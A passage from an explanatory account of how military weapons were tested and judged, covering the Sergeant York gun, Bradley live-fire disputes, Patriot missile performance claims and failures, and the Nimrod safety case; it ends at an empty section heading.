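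The conclusions became more favourable as the results moved up through the Army. Both test organisations had warned that the pass mark had limitations, but the Secretary's office left the warnings out. The Department of Defense told GAO that the experimentation centre had only taken an early look and that later evaluators had more and better data. This could explain the more favourable conclusions, but it doesn't explain why the office left out the warnings.

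The gun's availability was harder to dispute. The Army wanted it ready for action 90% of the time. The test agency measured 64% at best, and estimated that the figure would fall to 33% if time spent waiting for supplies and paperwork counted as downtime.

Time reported that Jack Krings, the director of the test office, declared the gun "not operationally effective" in protecting the force. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted this verdict over the Army's and cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64. The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985) quotes Weinberger as saying that the gun offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons and was not worth the extra cost.

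The Army had decided to produce the gun before Congress passed the law creating the test office, so the office's influence depended on Weinberger's willingness to listen. But according to Time, Congress would release further money only if he certified that the gun met the performance specifications in its contract. The gun failed to meet 22 of them, so he could hardly have certified it.

### The case for the gun

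Ambrose, by then Under Secretary of the Army, thought the Pentagon had judged the gun against the wrong threat. The gun had a range of four kilometres. Reports from the war in Afghanistan then described a Soviet helicopter that could hover six kilometres from its target and fire guided missiles, and the Pentagon made that threat the standard. In the 1985 test, pilots playing the Soviet side could stay out of the gun's range and destroy the force it was protecting. Ambrose told Stars and Stripes that the Army had pointed out the difference in range before the test. The Army had also argued that real Soviet pilots could not hit anything from six kilometres over Europe's cloudy, rolling country.

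This is a good defence of Ford, which had no reason to build a gun with a range nobody had ordered, but a weaker defence of the gun. Weinberger had to decide whether it would protect troops against the helicopters they were likely to face. If the intelligence was right, those helicopters would be six kilometres away, but if the Army was right about European weather, the test exaggerated the gun's weakness. The gun was also out of action at least a third of the time, which was unacceptable whichever view of the threat was correct.

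The Army also thought the faults were fixable. According to Stars and Stripes (1985), a top official in the Army's testing programme told Weinberger so a few days before the cancellation. *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reports that senior Army officials warned him the same week that a sudden stop would be unwise and uneconomic. Ford had gone into production without much time to correct its early mistakes, so further work might well have improved the gun. But the next operational test was not due until 1987, and Weinberger would have had to keep paying for the programme until then. The Department of Defense later agreed with GAO that the test results justified his decision.

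### Firing at a loaded Bradley

The Bradley carries infantry into battle alongside tanks. Unlike the M113 troop carrier it was replacing, it has a 25 mm gun and anti-tank missiles, so the soldiers ride with a large store of ammunition inside aluminium armour. Colonel James Burton, the Air Force officer in the Secretary's office, wanted to find out what would happen to the soldiers if a real anti-tank weapon hit a Bradley loaded for combat.

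In 1984 the Pentagon began a programme called Joint Live Fire to answer such questions by firing Soviet munitions at American equipment and American munitions at Soviet equipment. GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987) calls a target "full-up" if it contains everything that could burn or explode in combat, typically fuel, ammunition and hydraulic fluid. Burton wanted full-up tests. The Army preferred to fire at components and at vehicles without live ammunition or fuel, then use the results in computer models to estimate the damage from other hits.

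The Army's method had advantages. Components are cheap, and testers can repeat a shot while changing one thing at a time. A full-up shot may destroy an expensive vehicle and shows what happens at only one point of impact. If ten shots destroyed five vehicles, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of destruction would run from 19% to 81%. GAO agreed that most live-fire samples were too small for reliable statistics, and doubted that such tests would ever produce enough data to validate the models.

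But the models' most common output, the probability that a hit would knock out the vehicle, rested mainly on engineers' judgement, and many people who used the figure did not know this. The models also represented some important causes of casualties poorly or not at all. Tests on separate components can't fill those gaps if the danger comes from how the components interact, as when a fragment goes through a fuel tank and into stored ammunition. Full-up tests had already produced results that nobody had predicted. GAO concluded that other methods could supplement full-up tests but not replace them.

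The two sides also disagreed about where to aim. Suppose ammunition takes up a third of a vehicle's side. Ten shots at random points would hit the ammunition about three times on average, and the chance that all ten would miss it is (2/3)^10, or under 2%. Testers who choose each point of impact can miss it every time. Even if they have a good technical reason for each choice, the average damage then reflects their choices and doesn't predict what would happen in battle.

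The main charge against the Army's first series of Bradley tests, in 1985, was that the Army had avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. The official who monitored the tests for the Secretary's office, a job that Burton held, reported this, and also that the ammunition on board was a major hazard to the crew. Two other possible dangers were the burst of burning vapour when a warhead hits aluminium, and the halon gas in the fire extinguishers.

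GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) supported much of the criticism. It found that the Army had set test conditions that made the Bradley look less vulnerable, and that the Army's report used only a limited amount of the new information. The Army's report also didn't estimate how many soldiers a hit would kill or injure, or how often a hit would destroy the vehicle. Burton later described the dispute in a memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*, which HBO made into a comedy film. GAO's findings are better evidence than the memoir or the film because the auditors weren't defending their own part in the dispute.

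### The Army's reply

General Maxwell Thurman, the Army's vice chief of staff, answered the critics before a House subcommittee on 28 January 1986. His testimony appears in *Regarding Bradley Fighting Vehicle* (2023), an online copy of a hearing summary. He said that the Secretary's office had helped write the test plan, had approved it, and had watched the tests along with GAO. Ten of the 68 shots were at fully loaded vehicles. He said the Army had not fired at random because random shots could not produce "predictable, usable data", and that it saw no need for shots it already knew would be catastrophic.

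Thurman had a point about random shots if the aim was to improve a model, but a much weaker one if it was to find out how many soldiers would die. And designers who know only that a shot will destroy a vehicle don't know how the destruction begins, or whether they could delay it long enough for the crew to get out.

People can watch the same test and count different results. After shot 38, for example, the Secretary's analyst counted five casualties and the Army counted three. They disagreed partly over whether a ruptured eardrum made a soldier a casualty. Thurman said it did not, and pointed to the general beside him, who had ruptured an eardrum in Vietnam and gone on to win the Distinguished Service Cross in the same action. His example shows that a soldier can keep fighting with the injury, but not how many could.

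The Army's best argument for the Bradley was that armour is only one way to keep soldiers alive. The Bradley could destroy Soviet tanks at up to 3,750 metres, while the M113 had no comparable weapon, so a force with Bradleys might lose fewer people even if each vehicle was easy to destroy. Major General Edwin Burba, who ran the Army's infantry school, compared the Bradley to the F-15 fighter, which also relies on speed, agility and tactics because almost any hit can bring it down. Settling that argument would take an operational test rather than shots at a parked vehicle. GAO asked for new operational tests to show whether tactics made up for the Bradley's vulnerability. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that the Army's plans included neither enemy helicopters nor a mainly armoured enemy force, although the Army had used enemy tank forces to justify the vehicle.

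The dispute ended Burton's career. By his own account, the Air Force tried to transfer him out of the Pentagon while he was pressing for the tests, and Congress intervened. He retired in 1986 after a second attempt to transfer him.

### What the later tests changed

A second series of live-fire tests began in March 1986. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (November 1986) says that the Army suspended the series until it could settle a disagreement with the Department of Defense. In the armour half of Joint Live Fire, similar disputes helped delay the first of the originally planned tests by almost two years.

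The Army did change the Bradley. GAO's *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance* (1987) reports that the Army decided to rearrange the vehicle's ammunition because of test results. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) lists further changes, including armour against 30 mm shells, liners to protect the crew from flying debris, different fuel storage and modified automatic fire extinguishers. The Army also planned to add reactive armour, which explodes outwards to disrupt an incoming warhead, to about 600 vehicles and eventually to 4,500 of an expected 6,800. GAO put the modified vehicle's weight at 65,000 pounds, and the Army gave it a more powerful engine.

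These changes support Burton's view that the original vehicle was more dangerous to its crew than it needed to be, but they don't show that the Army should have cancelled it. Thurman had called the survivability tests "great" and welcomed improvements, but he wanted production to continue while the Army worked on them. Soldiers would receive some Bradleys before the Army had fixed the faults.

In 1986 Congress required full-up testing for new systems. The live-fire law, now Section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers major systems that protect their users in combat, as well as major munitions and missiles. Before a system that carries people can go beyond low-rate production, testers must take a vehicle or aircraft configured for combat and fire at it the kinds of munitions it is likely to face. The law puts the most emphasis on user casualties, which the Army's first Bradley report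 had left out. To waive full-up testing, the Secretary of Defense must certify to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, and explain how the department will assess the system instead.

The Sergeant York had not needed a law of this kind because the Army's operational test, though flawed, included the conditions in which the gun failed. Once the test office had the raw results, it could reject the Army's interpretation without another test. Burton had access to the Bradley results too, and Thurman told Congress that everyone agreed on the data. But that agreement settled little, because reanalyzing the data could not show what would have happened if the Army had fired at the places it chose not to aim at.

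## The Patriot missile and the dispute over how well it worked

The Army could choose where to shoot at a parked Bradley, but in a war the enemy also affects the conditions. Even combat, though, may not settle how well a weapon works. In the Gulf War of January and February 1991, the US Army fired 158 Patriot missiles at Iraqi Scuds, often in front of television cameras. Eight years later, people who had studied these engagements still disagreed about whether the Patriot had stopped most of the Scuds or almost none. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft.

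### How the Patriot works

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers with four missiles each. The radar follows both the target and the interceptor, and a computer in the control station steers the interceptor to meet the target. A fuse with its own small radar sets off the interceptor's warhead as the two pass, throwing out 50-gram pellets, so the interceptor doesn't have to touch the target. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, a review by an American Physical Society panel, put the lethal distance at 5 to 10 metres. A Scud and a Patriot that meet head-on can close at more than three kilometres a second, so they cover ten metres in about three thousandths of a second.

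No human can time such an explosion, and the crew has little time for any other decision. In the Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends targets and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the computer classifies an object, assigns a missile to it and fires unless an operator intervenes, which makes the Patriot an autonomous weapon. The operators choose the mode, tell the computer which kinds of object to engage and watch the display, but they depend on the computer for almost everything they know about the target.

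Engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft, and the Army adapted it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles only in the late 1980s. Davis (1992) told Congress in *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony for GAO, that the Army had only three of the improved missiles when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. To double the Scud's range, Iraq had lengthened its fuel tanks and made its warhead smaller. The modified Scud flew faster than the missiles the Patriot was meant to stop, and it tended to break up on the way down, so that the warhead spiraled among pieces of fuel tank.

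The Army and Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, adapted the software to the faster missile in less than a week and had about 600 improved interceptors in the region by the end of January. But they had not expected the Scuds to break up. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the crews or their computers fired at least 45% of the Patriots at debris or false targets.

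### From 96% to 59%

The Patriot's official success rate fell for more than a year after the fighting ended. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* gives the wartime claims of General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, and President George H. W. Bush. Sullivan and colleagues give the later overall rates.

| Date | Official claim |
|---|---|
| During the war | 33 out of 33 (Schwarzkopf); 41 out of 42 (Bush) |
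| March 1991 | 96% |
| May 1991 | 69% |
| December 1991 | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel, 59% overall |

These rates are per engagement, in which a battery fires one or more Patriots at a single Scud. There were about 44 engagements, 28 over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel, although the exact numbers are classified. The Army's final claim therefore amounts to about 26 successes and 18 failures.

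Some of the early exaggeration was an honest mistake. Crews and television viewers saw explosions in the sky and thought they were hits, but a Patriot that fails to find its target also explodes, as a safety measure. The House committee thought Bush and Schwarzkopf probably did not know their claims were false.

### What counted as a kill

The Congressional Research Service study *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) sets out the Army's definitions. In a "warhead kill", the Patriot made the Scud's warhead explode or burn in the air, or turned it into a dud. In a "mission kill", the Patriot diverted the Scud and the defended area suffered no significant damage. "No kill" meant the warhead exploded on the ground and caused significant damage.

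Under these definitions, a Scud that exploded in empty desert could easily count as a Patriot success. In about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, the Scud's predicted impact point was in open or thinly populated country. One of the Army's main sources was a draft report by its Ballistic Research Laboratory, which assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone found damage from it on the ground. Davis pointed out that some units had not looked for ground damage.

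Some Scuds also failed on their own. One dud landed in Israel before the Patriots arrived, and an observer told Hildreth that some warheads contained only concrete. If a Patriot had been fired at one of these, the Army could have credited it with a kill.

Patriot officials told GAO that Israeli assessors counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. The Army counted only damage from the warhead, even though it had described the Scud's falling fuel tank as an effective weapon. The Army's standard made sense for judging whether the Patriot could destroy a warhead, but Israel's came closer to measuring whether people on the ground were safe.

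The battery's computer gave another misleading sign of success by displaying a "probable kill" when the interceptor exploded at about the expected time and place. It could not detect whether any pellets had hit the Scud. The Patriot office's chief engineer told GAO that the system would record a kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the required distance. The pellets spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so at six times the distance the spray is 1/36 as dense. The Patriot's score, like the reading from the Mark 14's depth recorder, depended on the system that needed checking.

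### Missing data and interested scorers

Better records could have settled many of these cases. But the Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared a recorder might shut the system down during an attack. Operators could print some tracking data by pressing a button, but they seldom did when they expected a missile to hit them. Hildreth found printouts for only about 20% of the claimed warhead kills.

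The evidence on the ground was no better. One engineer investigated the Saudi impact sites for five days in February and 19 in March, often after people had filled in the craters and removed the debris. The resulting draft report covered only a third of the Saudi engagements. GAO found that a photograph in the report labelled as a disabled warhead showed a fuel tank.

The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet that an officer had compiled from telephone calls. In several entries, operators reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The officer told GAO that he had compiled the spreadsheet only to keep himself and his colleagues informed and had never intended it for analysing the Patriot's performance.

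Nine officials from the Patriot office and related Army offices scored the engagements with help from Raytheon, which the Army had paid $520,000 for its analysis by April 1992. They had good reason to involve the company, because few other people understood the system well enough to interpret its data. But both the Patriot office and Raytheon would benefit from a high score, and the gaps in the evidence gave them wide discretion. Hildreth said the Army could be seen as favouring whichever source suggested a kill when the evidence was incomplete. He told Congress that the Army's own data and methods supported only one warhead kill.

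The Army withdrew its first study and produced a second, which Major General Jay Garner presented to the House committee in April 1992. He called the Patriot's work "a miracle performance" and said the Army knew it had succeeded but had no scientific proof. He said the Army had collected the best data it could in a war rather than on a test range. Wartime conditions excuse the missing data, but they don't justify counting engagements as successes where data are missing.

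The second study rated only about 11 warhead kills, or 25% of the engagements, as high confidence. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed those cases and found strong evidence of kills in about 9% of engagements, or four Scuds. Such evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, and radar data showing that a Scud had slowed dramatically and shed debris. For the other 16%, the evidence showed at most that a Patriot had come close to the Scud.

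The 9% figure is the share of engagements for which good evidence of a kill happened to survive. People often misquote it as the Patriot's success rate, which GAO concluded nobody could establish from the available data.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that manufacturers and the Department of Defense had also made many overstated, misleading or unverifiable claims about other weapons used in the Gulf War, including the F-117 stealth aircraft and the Tomahawk cruise missile.

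### The Israeli assessments and the television tapes

The Israelis kept better records. They attached recorders to some batteries late in the war and examined impact sites soon after each attack, which was easier in and around Tel Aviv than in the Saudi desert. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told the House committee that Israeli officers credited the Patriot with destroying one warhead and perhaps partly damaging two more. In 1993, Moshe Arens, who had been Israel's defence minister, and Dan Shomron, its wartime chief of staff, said on television that the Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The Army's estimate of 40% would mean about six interceptions. Israel never officially released its studies, so outsiders could not check them either.

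Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started the public dispute in the United States. He compared damage in Israel before and after the Patriots arrived and found more afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was hard to reconcile with a 96% success rate. He and his colleague George Lewis then turned to the news footage, which they presented in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) as evidence the Army had ignored.

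A news camera records 30 frames a second. At the height of a typical interception, a Scud moves about 70 metres between frames, which seems far too coarse for measuring a miss of five metres. But Lewis and Postol only needed to identify misses that were much larger. They found the first frame in which a Patriot's fireball appeared and measured how far the Scud was from its centre, using the Scud's own movement between frames as their ruler. If the gap was N jumps long, the explosion had happened at most one jump earlier, so:

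true miss distance ≥ (N − 1) × distance the Scud travels between frames

An attempt counted as a clear miss only if N was at least three, which at that height meant a miss of at least 140 metres. Because a Patriot approaches a Scud nearly head-on, filming from an angle makes the gap and the jump look shorter by the same proportion, so N does not change.

They could measure 32 intercept attempts, of which 24 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they looked for signs that the warhead had survived, such as a flash when it reached the ground. They then added 12 Scuds with less complete footage, for a total of 29 engagements. They scored 28 as failures and one as uncertain, and found no clear case of a destroyed warhead. Postol put the median miss at 600 metres in The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*.

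Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who had cooperated with Raytheon, objected that even a perfect interception would look like a miss, because the Scud would have flown past the fireball before the camera took its next frame. His objection holds for small gaps but cannot explain a gap of three or more frame-to-frame jumps. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported that experts in universities, industry and government considered the tapes inadequate for judging hits and misses. But GAO collected these opinions without doing its own technical review of the videos, so its letter is not a test of the method.

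The physicists' panel examined the method but did not remeasure the tapes. Sullivan and colleagues dismissed most of the objections and found that the video scores contradicted the Army's. They counted only the 19 failures for which Lewis and Postol had a ground flash or extensive damage. The Army allowed for only 18 failures in the whole war, so the two sets of scores could not both be right, even if the Patriot had succeeded in all 25 remaining engagements. At the Army's rate of 59%, the chance of 25 successes in a row is about two in a million.

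The margin of one failure is small. If the 19 included the two Scuds that the Army said the Patriot had diverted, the contradiction would disappear, but the Patriot would still have needed 24 successes in the other 25 engagements. One of the panel's six members also doubted that the bright object in the videos was always the warhead.

### Raytheon's reply

Two Raytheon engineers, Stein and Kantelis, replied with Zimmerman in *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War"* (1999). They accepted eight of the 29 failures, those with extensive ground damage, and rejected most of the others. Twelve depended mainly on ground flashes, which they said could also come from burning fuel or the impact of a dead warhead. They added that in two of the supposed clear misses, searchers had recovered debris with Patriot parts or fragment holes in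 it. In their view, the video tests were so strict that the Patriot could hardly have passed them without making a Scud disintegrate.

If they were right about the flashes, there would be no contradiction with the Army's score. The panel's own figures partly support them. A whole Scud would hit the ground with about 2,700 million joules of energy, while the explosive in its warhead would release only 1,100 million. But a detached warhead would hit with only 74 million joules, and Iraq's Scuds typically broke up. The panel also argued that a warhead that reached the ground must either have exploded or been a dud, and the Army had reported only three duds among the Scuds that Patriots engaged. Stein and colleagues replied that the Army had counted only the duds it recovered in recognisable condition, and that small craters showed there were others.

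The evidence favours the critics on the main point, since the Israeli assessments and the videos both suggest a low success rate, and the Army never published the evidence for its higher figure. The assessments and videos do not establish that the rate was zero. Comparing the Army's score for each Scud with the corresponding tape would have settled much of the argument. In 1994 the American Physical Society offered to do this if the government let it see the classified data. The Department of Defense replied that another independent review would add little.

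Stein and colleagues doubted that a lower score would have changed the development of missile defence, because the threat from such missiles was real whatever the score. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an Army history, quotes Schwarzkopf as saying that the Patriot's success had "ensured [U.N.] coalition solidarity". A missile can have that effect if people believe it works, but troops who rely on it need to know how often it fails, because that affects where they sleep and how soon they take shelter.

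Both sides agreed that the programme office and manufacturer should not be the only judges of a weapon's performance in war. The panel wanted the people who knew the system best to help fix it during the fighting, as Raytheon's engineers had done very quickly. It also suggested sending technical staff with new weapons to collect data, because operators under attack have more urgent work. Combat results can settle a dispute over reliability only if someone records them and someone without a stake in the outcome assesses them.

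### The clock at Dhahran

The Patriot's worst failure of the war, which nobody disputes, came on 25 February 1991, when a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Alpha Battery, which was supposed to stop the Scud, never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

When the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar system then processed signals only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and kept tracking it. If the range gate was in the wrong place, the system discarded the real Scud's signal.

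The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the software converted into seconds by multiplying by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has an endless expansion, just as one third does in decimals. The computer had room for only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest. This made every tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. Alpha Battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second:

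3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 = 0.3433 seconds

At about 2,000 metres a second, a Scud travels 687 metres in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A slow clock need not have mattered, because the prediction depended on the time between two radar detections, and subtracting one time from the other would have removed any error they shared. According to Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, programmers adapting the software to faster missiles had introduced a more accurate time conversion but had not used it everywhere. The computer could therefore subtract a less accurate time from a more accurate one, leaving the full truncation error in the result.

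On 11 February the Patriot project office had received data from Israel's recorders showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. The shift grew in proportion to time, and the Patriot could not track a Scud once it reached 50%, so a battery would stop being able to track Scuds after about 20 hours. The office did not do this simple calculation because its officials assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long. The designers had expected batteries to move often and operate for only a few hours in one place.

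The office released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have cleared the error by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

Several kinds of evaluator could have prevented the failure at Dhahran. The developer could have run the software for a few days, as the Army did in an endurance test after the war. An independent tester could have done the same, but only by asking how troops would really use the battery. The Patriot would have passed a test that accepted the designers' assumption that it would run for only a few hours in one place. The crew at Dhahran knew how long their battery had been running but could not see the error on their screens, while the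 Israeli operators found it because they had recorders.

Once the project office had the Israeli data, it needed to tell every crew to restart the computer well before it had run for 20 hours straight. The office understood the error and the crew knew how long the computer had been running, but nobody combined this information.

### The aircraft shot down in 2003

The United States had improved the Patriot considerably by the time it invaded Iraq in March 2003. On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Then an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

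The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic that might have let them correct the mistake.

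The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it focused on recognising general threats rather than spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile heading for their radar, so the crew's decision was reasonable given what the computer showed them. The operator's approval added little protection because the operator had almost no independent information.

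The Patriot mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and published a summary in 2005. It judged the Patriot a success against missiles but criticised its largely automatic operation and the training that taught crews to trust the software, as people also tend to do with other automated systems in experiments. The board acknowledged that a heavy missile attack would require this much automation. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights far outnumbered the targets.

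Two losses in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test report. But of the eleven targets, nine missiles and two aircraft, almost one in five was friendly. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate per sortie is below one in 20,000, testers would need about 60,000 sorties without an error. No test range could provide that many, but testers could have looked for the causes of such errors instead. The Defense Science Board said that training exercises had already shown that the friend-or-foe equipment performed poorly, and that nobody had fixed it.

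Meanwhile, the Army again claimed a perfect record against missiles. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, called this "at best, a wild twisting of the facts". She cited the Army's own report, which documented 23 Iraqi launches and nine interceptions. Nine out of nine and nine out of 23 can both be accurate, since a Patriot can't reach every missile and there is no reason to fire at one that will land harmlessly. But neither figure includes the two aircraft. The public learned what had happened to the Tornado because Britain, which had lost the crew and did not operate the battery, held an inquiry and published its findings.

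Ten years later, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that Patriot training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. It had found the same fault in two earlier tests. This time the results were worse because the Army had moved many of the test unit's experienced operators to units about to deploy.

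## The Nimrod safety case and its independent adviser

Army officials and Raytheon scored the Patriot's engagements, and both stood to gain from a high score. One remedy is an independent check, which Britain's Ministry of Defence tried with the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of the safety case, the formal argument that the aircraft was safe. A project team in the ministry managed the work, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. QinetiQ approved BAE's reports without reading them, and the reports left unresolved a fire hazard that later killed 14 people.

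On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft over Helmand province in Afghanistan. The crew received two warnings within 90 seconds of finishing. They turned for Kandahar and followed their emergency drills, but the fire was in a part of the fuselage they could not reach. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning. This account comes from *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech by the barrister who led the official inquiry (Haddon-Cave, 2013).

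In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct (executive summary, in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The manufacturer had fitted the original duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Together these changes allowed fuel to reach pipes at 400 degrees.

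Quite possibly, no part of the aircraft broke. A valve released excess fuel, as designed, and the fuel ran back along the outside of the fuselage and in through the joints. The duct was carrying hot air, also as designed. Engineers who tested each part separately could have passed them all.

### What a safety case is

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for a given use in a given environment. British regulators used to rely mainly on detailed rules, which they wrote after accidents and struggled to keep up to date. With a safety case, the operator must explain why its activity is safe, so that a regulator can challenge the explanation. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil installations in 1992, after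 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The ministry extended the requirement to military aircraft in September 2002.

A safety case lists the hazards and estimates how likely each one is and how much harm it could do. It describes whatever reduces the risk and cites evidence that it works. A hazard stays open until the safety case shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a fire in the Nimrod's compartment, the argument could have been that fuel would rarely get in, that the duct would rarely be hot enough to light it, or that the crew could put the fire out.

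The Nimrod safety case made all three arguments, each based on false statements. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator Britain created after the accident, lists the errors in its guidance, the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*.

| Statement in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
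| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it in flight to supply air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

One leak a fortnight is 26 a year. If the figure in the safety case applied to a whole aircraft, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to produce that many leaks, which would take almost 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. If it applied to each coupling separately, the estimate would be closer to the actual leak rate, but still far too optimistic according to the manual.

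None of these errors was subtle. A Nimrod crew member could have corrected the statement about the duct in one conversation, and a mechanic could have corrected the one about leaks. But BAE involved nobody from RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, and few people there knew that the safety case existed. The full version could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton. The Mark 14's testers, by contrast, relied on a depth recorder with the same fault as the torpedo, so even careful work could have misled them.

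### Three organisations, one unread report

BAE started work in 2001 and handed over its reports in 2004 with 40% of the hazards left "open" and 30% "unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the fire risk from the duct. The Review found that BAE's managers gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that they had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained.

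The ministry's project team should still have noticed the gaps, because they were in the reports. It had put a relatively junior person in charge, without enough supervision, and it did not read the reports carefully. It also did not properly appoint a safety adviser to audit the case. After accepting BAE's work, the team classified the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

QinetiQ never established what its role as independent adviser involved. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, where its representatives asked no intelligent questions. It then approved BAE's work, contrary to the relevant regulations. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that the Review found QinetiQ's technical assurance manager had ultimate responsibility for ensuring that the company did not give such an approval. Haddon-Cave (2017), in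 *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the parties signed off the supposedly complete case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

People in all three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and thought they were writing down something they already knew. The record was weaker evidence than it seemed. If the fleet had gone 30 years without a fire of this kind, and each year counts as one trial, the formula for clean trials gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the yearly chance of such a fire. At that rate, the chance of one in the next ten years would be 63%. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in use for only about 15 of those years, which raises the bound to 18% a year. These figures also assume that conditions stayed the same, but the aircraft were ageing and the RAF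 was flying them hard over Iraq and Afghanistan. One earlier Nimrod had also ditched in the sea after a fire that could not be put out.

The project team was also under pressure to save money. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% over about five years, and it reorganised repeatedly to do so. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, says these demands distracted the team from safety, which partly explains its leaders' failures but does not excuse them. The team's leader said he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of senior officers above him.

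### The companies' responses

BAE Systems (2009) accepted full responsibility for its failings in the safety review and apologised unreservedly. It said it had already applied the lessons from the RAF's own 2007 inquiry. In another statement that day, included in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash [includes company responses]*, BAE said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report before responding in detail and would seek to learn from everything in it.

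BAE was right that some doubt remains. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and investigators worked largely from photographs and recordings. They disagreed about where the fuel came from, and the RAF's inquiry gave a leaking coupling as much weight as an overflow. This does little for BAE's defence, because either source would have put fuel on the same duct, and a competent analysis of H73 would have covered both. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct lit the fuel, and he concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident.

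### Independent on paper

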